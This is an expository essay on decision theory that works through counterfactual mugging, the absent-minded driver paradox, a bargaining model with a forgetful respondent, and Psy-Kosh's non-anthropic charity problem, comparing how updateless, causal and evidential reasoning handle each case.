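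Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is fallible. Suppose its forecast is right with probability r, whether the agent would pay or refuse. Under the prior, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 dollars on average and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better if r is above 0.505. Dai required only that choosing to pay make a favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. With Nesov's amounts, the increase must exceed one percentage point.

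A causal reasoner needs more than the prior to justify paying. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* argues that to act as it would ideally have committed to act, an agent must choose its decision rule instead of its decision and stop conditioning on its observations. An agent that chooses a rule but conditions on tails still compares −$100 with $0. An agent that keeps the prior but counts only the causal effects of handing over the money finds that paying lowers its expected payoff by $50, since the payment doesn't cause the forecast. An agent that makes both changes finds that paying raises its expected payoff by $4,950, provided the forecast depends on its rule. UDT1.0 can compare single acts and still pay because it considers what would happen if its algorithm gave a different output, and Omega's forecast changes with that output.

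### When the agent could have committed

Nesov observed that an agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to lose $1,000 if it refused Omega. After tails, paying would cost $100 and refusing would cost $1,000, so even an updating agent would pay. Such an agent would sign the contract if offered it before the toss, but not after learning that the coin landed tails.

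Suppose Omega examines the agent at noon and forecasts then whether the agent will pay, allowing for anything the agent may sign later. Omega tosses the coin at one o'clock and announces the result at two. The table shows the expected value of signing and of declining for an agent that would refuse to pay if it had not signed. Here, q is the agent's probability, at the time of the offer, that Omega has forecast payment.

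| Time of the offer | CDT: sign / decline | EDT: sign / decline |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00, before the examination | $4,950 / $0 | $4,950 / $0 |
| 12:30, after the examination and before the toss | 5,000q − 50 / 5,000q | $4,950 / $0 |
| 2:00, after the agent learns that it was tails | −$100 / $0 | −$100 / $0 |

At eleven, signing causes Omega to find an agent that will pay, so both CDT and EDT recommend it. At half past twelve, the forecast already exists. A CDT agent reasons that signing cannot change the forecast and adds an even chance of losing $100, so signing is $50 worse than declining whatever the value of q. An EDT agent treats its own signature as evidence of what Omega foresaw at noon. Omega almost certainly forecast payment if the agent signs and refusal if it declines, so EDT still recommends signing. The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

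The CDT agent changes its mind at noon, when it can no longer influence the forecast, though it has learned nothing about the coin. At eleven it would pay almost $4,950 for the chance to sign, and at half past twelve it would pay almost $50 to avoid being bound. The EDT agent changes its mind at two, when it learns the result. Between one and two the coin has already landed, but the agent gives heads a probability of one half, so it still signs.

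EDT's answer at half past twelve depends on the assumption that the agent's signature is still evidence about Omega's forecast. If Omega had shown the agent the forecast at a quarter past twelve, signing would no longer be evidence about it. The contract would then cost $50 under EDT, as it does under CDT.

Soares and Fallenstein find the same pattern in a case with no coin. A CDT agent is about to be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent would reprogram itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change. Afterwards it would not, because it regards the copy's choice as independent of its own. They generalise that a CDT agent that can modify itself will prepare well for problems of this kind that begin later, but will go on doing badly in those that have already begun.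 For a CDT agent, counterfactual mugging has already begun once the agent has been examined, even if the coin has not yet been tossed.

### From the best policy to the payment

The argument for paying has three premises: paying is the better policy judged by the agent's prior, the agent would have committed to paying if it could have, and not having had the chance to commit should not change what it does now.

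Whether the first premise holds depends on what else the prior contains. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega has an expected value of 4,950(1 − p) dollars and refusing has an expected value of 10,000p dollars. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33, so the agent should refuse if the two predictors are equally likely. An agent that keeps its prior must count No-mega's possible reward even after meeting Omega, whereas an agent that updates can ignore it.

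A defender can answer that the thought experiment stipulates the prior and that Omega is the only predictor in it. That is a fair answer for a test of decision theories, but an agent outside the thought experiment would have to estimate how many predictors reward payers and how many reward refusers, without using the fact that it has just met one of them.

The premise may also beg the question, because $4,950 is an average over heads and tails, and the dispute is about whether heads should still count after the coin has landed tails. Defenders of paying reply that people study decision theory to settle how they will decide in future, and both results are still possible in future muggings. This is a good reason to adopt a rule of paying in those muggings, but a weaker reason to pay for an agent that first hears of the game after losing.

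The premise about commitment is true of an EDT agent at any time before it learns the result, but of a CDT agent only before the examination. If Omega examined the agent's program before the agent was switched on, CDT would never have recommended the contract. The CDT agent could wish that its designer had built it differently, but it would have no earlier choice of its own to stick to.

Refusing to pay costs the agent $1,000 if it signed the contract and nothing if it didn't. So even where the premise holds, both sides can agree that the agent should have signed but disagree about whether it should pay when it hasn't.

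Soares and Fallenstein close this gap by assuming that agents do better to act as they would have committed to act. They note that a CDT agent will pay to bind itself to a policy it would otherwise abandon. An agent that followed the policy without being bound would avoid that cost and would not depend on anyone offering it a contract. This favours building such an agent, because the builder chooses before the coin lands.

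One commenter on Nesov's post tried to apply the point to the agent's own choice. Suppose the coin had landed heads and Omega had apologised, explaining that it would have given the agent $10,000 but had found that the agent would refuse to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it were the kind that pays. Since heads and tails are equally probable, it should want to be that kind of agent, which means paying when asked. Another commenter objected that heads and tails are no longer equally probable, because Omega has already announced tails.

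The comparison with Newcomb's problem favours the objector. An agent that never committed itself, but acts as if it had, gets the million in Newcomb's problem but loses $100 in the mugging. Philosophers who defend resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan one has adopted, can explain why an agent that adopted the policy should follow it. Their explanation doesn't apply here because this agent never adopted a plan.

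*Embedded Agency* (2019) points to another limit of UDT, which makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation the agent may face. An agent that had never thought of Omega had no prior probability or policy for the game. It can reconstruct what it would have thought, but it has to decide how much of its present knowledge to leave out.

Everyday intuitions are hard to use here. In another comment on the post, a promoter arrives at a house with the last two tickets of a lottery, one of which wins $10,000. The owner is out, so a neighbour buys one for her for $100. It loses, and he asks her for his money back. Several readers thought she owed it, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But she will go on living next to him and may want him to do the same again, and nobody has these reasons to pay Omega. It is also unclear whether he would have kept a winning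 ticket for himself if he had expected her not to repay him for a losing one.

### A gain in a history that did not happen

The hardest objection to paying is that the coin did not land heads, so it is irrelevant that an agent disposed to refuse would have lost $10,000 on heads. An agent that pays gives up real money to benefit only a version of itself that does not exist.

The forum essay *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that reasoning about which agents "win" cannot answer an objection of this kind. Its main example is blackmail by a predictor, but the same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. If a disposition has higher expected utility, an agent has a reason to acquire it in advance. An agent that hasn't acquired it needs a further claim about what is real or what its decision can affect to justify acting as the disposition requires. The essay describes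 three such claims and adds in a footnote that the agent might simply care about alternative realities.

On one of these views, other branches of reality exist, and the agent pays to benefit people in them. This would justify paying if the coin landed heads in some branch. Nesov meant his postscript to exclude nearly all such branches, at least those of quantum physics.

On another view, an agent's decision can determine past events or make its own situation impossible. This may justify refusing blackmail, because a predictor that foresees the refusal makes no threat. It does not justify paying in the mugging, because Omega asks for the money whenever the coin lands tails, and neither paying nor refusing could have made it land heads.

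The remaining claim is that the agent is, or may be, an abstract computation whose output determines what happens in both histories. This is close to how Dai first presented his theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where he suggested taking all mathematical structures into account by default. Replying to the essay, he pointed out that his post had been explicit about these assumptions. (An agent that suspects it is running inside Omega's prediction has a different reason to pay, because the $10,000 might then go to its real counterpart.)

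It is disputed whether caring is enough on its own. The essay calls it a formal trick, because nobody cares about things they don't at some level believe to be real. Dai's post had allowed for direct preferences about mathematical structures, whether or not they exist physically. If he is right, no fact about the world obliges a person to pay or refuse. Two agents with the same beliefs could then disagree about whether to pay, just as they might disagree about how much to give to strangers.

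Chris Leong and cousin_it independently found a symmetric version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that pays on both heads and tails is certain to gain $9,900, while one that refuses on both is certain to get nothing. An agent that ignores what it would have done on the other result can therefore end up with less money in the actual history.

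This shows that behaviour in unrealised histories can matter, but not that welfare in them does. An updating EDT agent can pay in the symmetric game for its own benefit if it takes its payment on heads as evidence that it would also have paid on tails. The same agent can, without inconsistency, refuse in Nesov's game, and it does so because no such evidence can bring it any money there.

A card game in *Embedded Agency* has the same structure as the mugging but doesn't need a superhuman predictor. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to an opponent who understands how she thinks. Suppose the opponent then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she always hides the card, he says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. If she shows only low cards, she loses nothing on those but a dollar on each high card,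 because hiding it reveals that it is high. Her average loss with this second policy is 50 cents.

Before Alice sees her card, hiding every card is better on average by 25 cents than showing the low ones. Once she sees a low card, showing it saves her 25 cents, so an updating agent shows it. If she hides it, the benefit goes to the Alice who might have drawn a high card, just as paying Omega benefits the agent who might have won the toss. Keeping a secret even when one has nothing to hide is familiar behaviour, which makes the policy of paying look less strange. However, people usually do this because they expect to play again, and the case for hiding a low card in a single game is no stronger than the case for paying Omega.

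### Caring about unrealised histories to a degree

Dai later asked whether an agent had to choose between full concern for unrealised histories and none. In his modified version, Omega asks for $100 on tails and pays only $101 on heads. Under the prior probabilities, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100, or 50 cents. A fully updateless agent therefore still pays, but an agent that cared somewhat less about the unrealised history would not.

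Let w be the weight that an agent gives to a gain in a history that did not happen, where 1 is full concern and 0 is none. After tails, the agent pays if w times the prize on heads exceeds $100. This requires a weight above 0.01 in Nesov's game, where the prize is $10,000, and above 0.99 in Dai's variant, where it is $101. An agent with a weight of one half would therefore pay in Nesov's game and refuse in Dai's. An agent with a weight of 0 behaves exactly as an updater does.

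The large prize in Nesov's game therefore makes it hard to see how much a person must care about unrealised histories in order to pay. It also gives her a reason to pay when she is merely unsure whether those histories matter. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that they matter as much as the actual one, and a 98% chance that they don't matter at all. She then values the lost $10,000 at $200. By that calculation she should hand over the $100, even though she thinks the argument for paying is probably wrong. In the $101 variant, she values the lost prize at only about $2, so she keeps her money.

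Dai also suggested that an agent's concern for others could be updateless while its concern for itself changes with what it observes. Such an agent might pay if the $10,000 would have gone to a charity and refuse if it would have gone to its own bank account. He took these intermediate positions seriously because he had come to see problems with being fully updateless, particularly for an agent with selfish values.

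Partial concern for the unrealised history reduces the conflict between planning and acting but does not remove it. Before the toss, both histories are still possible, so the agent gives both full weight and would commit to paying the $100 for any prize above $100. After tails, an agent that gives the heads history a weight of one half pays only if the prize was above $200. If the prize was $150, the agent would have signed a contract beforehand to pay, but without a contract it refuses when Omega asks.

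## The absent-minded driver

An agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging does so after learning that the coin landed tails. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes an agent that wants to abandon its own best plan without having learned anything of that kind. A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember, or have any way to tell, whether he has already passed another.

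The forum's entry *Absent minded driver dilemma* points out that only the driver's poor memory links his decisions at the two exits. There is no predictor in the story. The two exits form an information set, a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. An agent has imperfect recall if it has forgotten something it knew or did earlier. The driver has an extreme form called absentmindedness, in which the agent cannot tell whether it has already faced its current decision.

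### The plan made in the bar

The driver can make only one observation, "I am at an exit", so his policy is a single probability p of continuing, which applies at every exit he reaches. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. He does better, averaging 1.25, if he tosses a coin at each exit and continues on heads. He then ends up in the disastrous area half of the time, at home a quarter of the time and at the motel a quarter of the time. He needs a fresh toss at each exit, because a single toss in the bar would only choose between always leaving and always continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with proving in 1957 that randomising at the decision points can beat every fixed plan only in problems with absentmindedness.

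For any p, the driver gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of the expected payoff is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best policy to choose in advance is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

### The change of mind at the exit

Suppose the driver has no coin and plans to continue. On reaching an exit, he reasons that his plan takes him past both, so he gives each a probability of one half. Leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice as much as his plan. But if he would leave now, he would also have left at the first exit, so he must be at the first exit, where he should continue, and this returns him to his original plan.

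People usually abandon a plan because their preferences have changed or because they have learned something about the world. The driver wants what he wanted in the bar, and he was already certain there that he would reach an exit, so reaching one teaches him nothing about the world. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles: keeping to an optimal plan unless one's information or preferences change, and maximising expected payoff at every decision given one's current beliefs. The case tests whether updating can overturn a plan when the only change is that the agent no longer knows where he is.

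A coin does not remove the conflict. Let α be the probability the driver gives to being at the first exit. From there, a rule of continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p². From the second exit it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. He therefore values the rule at

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), or at zero if that number is negative. This agrees with the plan only if α = 1, when he is sure that he is at the first exit.

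The driver has no reason to be sure that he is at the first exit. In nine typical journeys under the plan, he arrives at the first exit nine times and at the second six times, so nine of his fifteen arrivals are at the first exit and α is 3/5. This is thirder weighting, which weights each possible history by how many times the agent's present situation occurs in it. With α = 3/5, the formula gives p = 1/3. The driver now values this new rule at 1.8 and his old plan at 1.6, so he wants to switch. But if he followed the new rule from the start, six journeys in nine would end in the disastrous area, two at home and one at the motel, for an average payoff of 1.

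The calculation evaluates a new rule using beliefs that fit the old one. A driver who continues one time in three should be 3/4 sure that he is at the first exit, and by the formula he should then continue half of the time. That changes his beliefs again. He stops revising only when his belief matches his rule, which requires α = 1/(1 + p). Substituting this into the formula gives p = (4 − 3p)/6, so p = 4/9, and he leaves at each exit with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only time-consistent policy. Its expected payoff, calculated in the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19.

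Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, considers a driver whose probability α of being at the first intersection depends on the rule he is evaluating, where each rule is a probability p of continuing. Substituting 1/(1 + p) for α before maximizing gives an expected value of (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53.

| Chance of continuing | How the driver arrives at it | Value in the bar |
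|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Re-optimises the rule with beliefs based on the old plan | 1.00 |
| 4/9 | Re-optimises until belief and rule match | 1.19 |
| about 0.53 | Lets his beliefs vary with the rule he is considering | 1.28 |
| 2/3 | Keeps to the plan | 1.33 |

### Choosing for one exit at a time

All three departures from the plan assume that the driver at an exit is choosing a rule for both exits. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accepted that the considerations in the bar and at the exit differ, but denied that there was a paradox. They say that the driver at an exit can determine his action "only there, and not at the other intersection", in a passage quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They grant that any reasoning that persuades him at one exit must also persuade him at the other, and that he knows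 this. A rule is therefore acceptable if, expecting to follow it at the other exit, he has no reason to depart from it at this one.

The plan passes this test. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit and assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit.

- Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing now is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

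Since the two acts are equally good, so is any mixture of them, and he has no reason to change his plan.

Continuing with probability 2/3 is the only rule that passes. Let b be the chance that the driver continues now and c the chance that he continues at the other exit, and suppose his belief about where he is also depends on c. His expected payoff is (4b + 4c − 6bc)/(1 + c), whose slope in b is (4 − 6c)/(1 + c). If c is below 2/3, he should continue for certain, and if it is above 2/3, he should leave for certain. The numerator, 4 − 6c, is also the slope at c of the plan's value, V, so the incentive to depart from the rule disappears exactly where V peaks.

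On this reply, the driver still updates, uses thirder weighting and maximises expected utility. The only change is that he cannot now choose his act at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein had already worked out the same solution, partly in discussions with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson, but regarded it as one reasonable model among several. Responding to their critics, they borrowed the critics' phrase to ask what "mysterious psychic process" would make the driver think he would change his mind only this once, when he would face identical circumstances at the next exit.

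The best plan passes the test, but the test gives the driver little reason to follow it. If he is certain that he would continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, all his options now are worth 8/5, so he is indifferent between them. Schwarz asks how a driver who knows that he will be indifferent at every exit can be certain that he would continue with that probability.

The test also fails for a driver who has no coin and must either always leave or always continue. If he expects to continue at the other exit, leaving now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he expects to leave at the other exit, he must be at the first, where continuing gets him 4 and leaving gets him nothing. Neither rule is stable, although always continuing is the better plan. Aumann and his co-authors did not find this version particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein thought the paradox was strongest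 here. They argued that rationality concerns choice from a given set of options, and that set may not include a coin.

### Why the plan seems to gain value on the road

The plan's expected payoff is 4/3 when the driver calculates it in the bar and 8/5 when he calculates it at an exit, even if he never considers changing the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern treated this discrepancy as a separate puzzle. In the bar, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip. He would refuse that price at the first exit, even though he was certain to get there.

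In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) isolate the effect by removing the decision about where to drive. A passenger rides in a car that has a 1/2 chance of leaving the road at each of two exits. At the start, he assigns a probability of 1/4 to the car passing both. When he is at an exit but can't tell which one, he assigns a probability of 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits therefore has an expected loss of $5 at the start and an expected gain of $3.33 at an exit.

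He is right to refuse a ticket at the start and buy one at every exit. On half of his trips he buys one losing ticket, on a quarter he buys two losing tickets, and on a quarter he buys two winning tickets. His average gain per trip is −$15 − $15 + $35 = $5. Buying at every exit, unlike buying at the start, gives him more tickets on the trips where tickets are more likely to win.

The driver's 8/5 is an average of the same kind. Under his plan, nine journeys yield a total of 12, or 4/3 each. Every journey that yields anything reaches both exits, so an average over his fifteen arrivals counts that 12 twice, giving 24/15, or 8/5. Counting by arrivals gives the right odds for a bet that someone offers him afresh at each exit. But he makes each journey only once, so the average per arrival is the wrong measure of his driving policy. A commenter under Wei Dai's 2009 post on the case, also called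 *The Absent-Minded Driver*, explained the rule of 0.53 in this way. The rule's formula, (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), equals 2V(p)/(1 + p), the average payoff per arrival. Continuing more often adds arrivals, which lowers that average, so a driver who maximizes it leaves too often.

The higher value at the exit does not by itself give the driver a reason to abandon the plan. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Remarks on the absentminded driver* similarly concludes that the driver's evaluation of his strategy changes but the danger of dynamic inconsistency is only apparent.

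### The driver's beliefs and his theory of choice

Spohn (2025) argues in *The Puzzle of the Absent-Minded Driver is Not about Absent-Mindedness* that the puzzle concerns indexical belief, which is belief about which of several indistinguishable situations one is in. Thirder weighting is one way to form such beliefs. Halfer weighting instead keeps the probability of each history and divides it among the indistinguishable situations within it. Under the plan, the driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1/3 and goes on to the second with probability 2/3. Dividing the 2/3 equally between the two exits makes the probability of being at the first exit α = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

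According to Schwarz, this removes the paradox if the driver treats his current choice as settling what he does at both exits, as an EDT agent would. Every journey reaches at least one exit, so arriving at an exit doesn't rule out any journey. A halfer therefore gives each destination the same probability as he did in the bar. He values continuing with probability p at 4p − 3p², and so continues with probability 2/3, which maximizes that value.

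The halfer's view leads to a strange belief about chance. Suppose he learns that he is at the first exit and is about to toss a coin with a 2/3 chance of landing on "continue". Before learning this, he gave "first exit and continue" and "first exit and leave" a probability of 1/3 each. He therefore now gives continuing a probability of only 1/2, although he knows the coin's bias and hasn't tossed it yet.

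Piccione and Rubinstein found another problem. Suppose an agent is woken and offered a bet once if a fair coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and at the second offer she doesn't remember the first. Each bet wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A halfer gives heads a probability of one half at every offer, so she expects to gain 5 cents by accepting. But if she always accepts, she wins $1.10 on heads and loses $2 on tails, an average loss of 45 cents. A halfer who follows EDT can avoid this loss, because she treats accepting now as evidence that she accepts both times, and so counts the loss on tails as $2.

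A halfer who follows CDT fares worse than the other drivers. Holding his choice at the other exit fixed, he prefers to continue for certain if he expects to continue with a probability below about 0.74, and to leave for certain if he expects a higher one. No rule is stable for him, even if he can randomize. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz shows the same instability with simpler payoffs of 1 for home and 0 for everything else. The best plan is then to toss a fair coin at each exit, which is worth 1/4, but a driver who has decided to do this thinks he would get 1/2 by continuing.

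| | EDT: the present choice settles both exits | CDT: the act at the other exit stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder weighting | Continues with probability 0.53 | Only 2/3 is stable |
| Halfer weighting | Continues with probability 2/3 | No stable rule |

An updating driver can thus recover the plan in two ways, by combining thirder weighting with CDT or halfer weighting with EDT. Later writers proved a general theorem based on these pairings. The 4/9 rule mixes the two approaches, since the driver treats his choice as determining what he does at both exits but holds fixed his belief about which exit he is at. This is hard to defend because the probability that he has reached the second exit depends on the rule he is changing.

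### What else the driver might control

The journal that published the case printed several replies alongside it. Piccione and Rubinstein sort them by whether the agent plans before setting out and by how much of his later behaviour he can control once he is driving.

Itzhak Gilboa allowed no planning stage. He replaced the driver with two agents, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. If both follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is to continue two times in three. But if one always leaves and the other always continues, they get home whenever the one who continues acts first, which is half of the time, for an average payoff of 2. The driver cannot achieve this, because nothing tells him which agent he is. Dai's two copies could give different answers only because each saw a different number. Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that anyone at an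 exit would think of himself as two people.

Halpern kept the planning stage but assumed that the driver reconsiders only at the first exit he reaches. That fixes α at 1, and the formula gives 2/3. One possible justification is that a driver who wants to change his plan can infer that he has not had the chance before. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that if the driver draws conclusions from wanting to change his plan, he should also draw conclusions from not wanting to. They added that finding his plan still acceptable doesn't show that he is at the first exit.

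*Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997) lets the agent revise only his present act and what he would do in situations that the plan never reaches. Its example involves ordinary forgetting. A player sees whether a fair coin landed left or right, and can stop with 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets the result and has to name it. A correct answer pays 5 for left or 6 for right, and a wrong answer pays nothing. Her best plan is to stop after left, go on after right and answer "right", which is worth 4 on average. Having seen left, she might prefer to go on and answer "left" for 5. But by the time she answers, she will have forgotten this change of mind, so she will assume that she followed the plan, conclude that the coin landed right, and answer "right".

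Every optimal plan passes Battigalli's test, but some inferior ones do too. If she plans instead to go on after left, stop after right and answer "left", she averages only 3.5, and no single change the test allows would improve the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also questioned his assumption that someone who cannot pass on information cannot pass on an instruction. An officer at the front may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still be able to tell it to fire. Likewise, a person may forget a long report but remember what she decided after reading it.

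Barton Lipman rejected the search for a single correct model of an agent with imperfect recall. He described an approach in which the driver assumes that the rule he picks now will apply at this exit and any later one, and so leaves with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein agreed with him that the standard description of the problem leaves the answer open. They had called commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but had no settled view about what the driver should think at the exit.

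To show that the difficulty remained, they imagined a driver who uses a computer program to make his choice. At each exit, the program displays its probability of continuing, and the driver can press Y to accept it. If he presses N, he replaces the program with one that continues with a different fixed probability at this exit and any later one. Rationality seems to require pressing Y whatever the replacement is. Yet if the program continues with probability 2/3, the replacement continues with probability 1/3, and the driver believes that he would have pressed Y earlier, then N is worth 1.8 to him and Y only 1.6. Given that belief, Y is at least as good as N for every replacement only if the program continues with probability 4/9.

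The buttons, however, change the problem the driver faces in the bar, because a replaced program stays replaced and so gives him a crude memory. With a replacement of 1/3, always pressing Y is worth 4/3 and always pressing N is worth 1, but pressing N one time in four is worth 1.375. The best plan for the new problem therefore includes sometimes pressing N. The example shows that accepting the old plan's output is not always rational when the driver gains a new option, but it does not show that he should depart from the best plan for the options he has.

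### An updateless driver

An updateless agent does not need α, the probability of being at the first exit. In Dai's formulation, a world-program calls the driver's decision algorithm at the first exit and, if it returns "continue", calls it again at the second. Dai gives the algorithm a random string at each exit, and it maximises the average payoff by returning "exit" on a third of the possible strings. In the comments on the post, he conceded that a method that ignores α is not very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

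He also wondered why the 1997 analysis did not simply have the driver remember the best plan, or work it out again at each exit, and carry it out. This works on the highway because there is only one best value of p. (Finding it takes a line of algebra, though it can be very hard in larger problems with imperfect recall.) Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, show how this approach can go wrong when two plans tie. In a symmetric version of the forgotten coin toss, stopping is worth 2, a correct answer 3 and a wrong one −6. The two best plans, going on only after left and going on only after right, are each worth 2.5 on average. If the player forgets which of them she adopted, working out the best plan again will not tell her what to answer, and a guess is worth −1.5 on average. A prudent player who expects to forget might therefore stop every time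 and take the 2. She faces the same difficulty as two copies that agree on which policies are best but not on which one to follow.

Whether the best plan matches the stable rule also depends on how the agent forgets. On the highway, the driver is equally confused at both exits, so the two exits form one group. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Oliver Board drops the assumption that decision points fall into separate groups like this, and constructs a case in which the best plan fails the test of Aumann and his co-authors.

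### Bargaining with someone who loses track

*Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026) applies the driver's predicament to negotiation. In each period up to a deadline, a proposer offers a respondent one of two deals. They prefer different deals, but both would rather have either deal than none. The proposer can tell which period it is, but the respondent cannot.

Suppose there are two periods, neither side minds waiting, and each side values its preferred deal at 4, the other deal at 2 and no deal at 0. A respondent who could keep track of time would accept either deal in the last period. The proposer would therefore insist on the deal she prefers, and the respondent would gain nothing by holding out.

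A respondent who loses track of which period it is can credibly reject the proposer's preferred deal. In one equilibrium, he accepts that deal half of the time whenever she offers it. In the last period, she is so indifferent between insisting on it, which gives her a half chance of 4, and conceding, which gives her 2 for certain. She insists in the first period and concedes half of the time in the second. When the respondent hears her preferred offer, he is 80% sure that it is the first period. Rejecting the offer in the first period leads to a second period worth 2.5 to him, while rejecting it in the second leaves him with nothing. Rejecting is therefore worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 to him, the same as accepting.

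The two sides agree immediately in half of negotiations and in the second period in three-eighths, while the remaining eighth end without a deal. The respondent averages 2.25, up from 2 with a perfect memory, and the proposer's average falls from 4 to 3. The respondent's confusion gives him bargaining power but lowers their combined average from 6 to 5.25.

Wittbrodt evaluates the respondent's choice the way Aumann and his co-authors evaluate the driver's, holding fixed what the respondent would do in other periods. He proves that this gives the same equilibria as when the respondent commits in advance to a single probability of accepting. In the example, if the respondent commits to accepting with probability p against this proposer, his expected payoff is 2 + p − p², which is highest at p = 1/2.

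The respondent therefore need not have a bad memory. A union's bargaining committee may know the date but have a mandate that lists acceptable offers without saying how the list should change as the deadline approaches. Delay is possible in such negotiations, but two other equilibria have none. In one, the proposer gets her own deal immediately, and in the other she offers the respondent's deal from the start because he would reject hers. If the two sides can divide a sum of money in any proportion, the proposer can pre-empt a later concession by making a slightly smaller one now, and delay can occur in equilibrium only if neither side minds waiting.

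## Ten volunteers and one coin: when being asked is evidence

The absent-minded driver's plan looks better from an exit than from the bar because averaging over arrivals counts the longer journeys twice. People with perfect memories can have the same problem if a coin toss determines how many of them have to act. *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* describes ten people who all want to raise as much as possible for a charity. A host puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads he makes one of them, picked at random, a "decider", and on tails he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many others there are. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the host donates as follows.

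| | Heads, one decider | Tails, nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say nay | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

Before the toss, a plan to say "yea" is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550 on average, and a plan to say "nay" is worth $700, so the ten volunteers agree to say "nay".

Suppose one of them, Ana, then hears that she is a decider. Her chance of hearing this was 9/10 on tails and 1/10 on heads, so she gives tails a probability of 0.9. If all the deciders say yea, the expected donation is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, while nay still yields $700. Ana now favours yea. But every decider can do the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the charity receives $550 on average.

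The case of the charity and its ten supporters is a later version of a problem from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Outlawing Anthropics*. In the original, a mathematical fact that serves as a coin flip determines whether 18 of an agent's 20 copies wake in green rooms or only two do. If all the copies in green rooms agree, each of them gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. The expected value of agreeing is −$20 in advance and +$5.60 for a copy that has seen green. Yudkowsky took this as a reason not to update on "anthropic" evidence, meaning evidence about one's own existence or place among observers. A commenter called Psy-Kosh replied, in *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, that twenty ordinary people drawing marbles from a bucket would face the same problem.

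Psy-Kosh's point applies to Ana too. She is a particular person who had an even chance of being a decider, and she conditions on a message she might not have received. The story has no copies, memory loss or predictor, and all ten people want the same thing.

### One donation, nine deciders

Someone who hears that she is not a decider gives heads a probability of 0.9, so she values the yea plan at 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190. Since Ana was equally likely to hear either message, the plan's value in advance is the average of $910 and $190, or $550. A decider values yea at $210 more than nay, while a non-decider values it at $510 less. Ana's calculation leaves out the cases in which she is not a decider and other people, reasoning as she does, say yea.

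A commenter on the ten-person version noticed that nine of the ten people correctly guess how the coin landed in every run. On tails, those nine are the deciders, but on heads, the one person who guesses wrong is the sole decider. The people who control the donation are therefore right in only half of the runs.

We can also count the twenty equally likely cases, ten with a different sole decider and ten with a different person left out. If all deciders say yea, the twenty cases raise $11,000, or $550 each. They contain 10 + 90 = 100 deciders, and averaging over deciders instead of cases counts each $1,000 donation nine times, which gives $91,000/100 = $910. This would be the right average if each decider's answer produced its own donation. A case has five deciders on average, so the yea plan would then raise $4,550 per case and the nay plan $3,500, and updating and planning would both favour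 yea.

One way to correct the count is to give each decider credit for only her share of the joint result. For Ana, yea is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. Yudkowsky credited the idea of dividing responsibility this way to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and reported that his own first reaction was "Ewwww".

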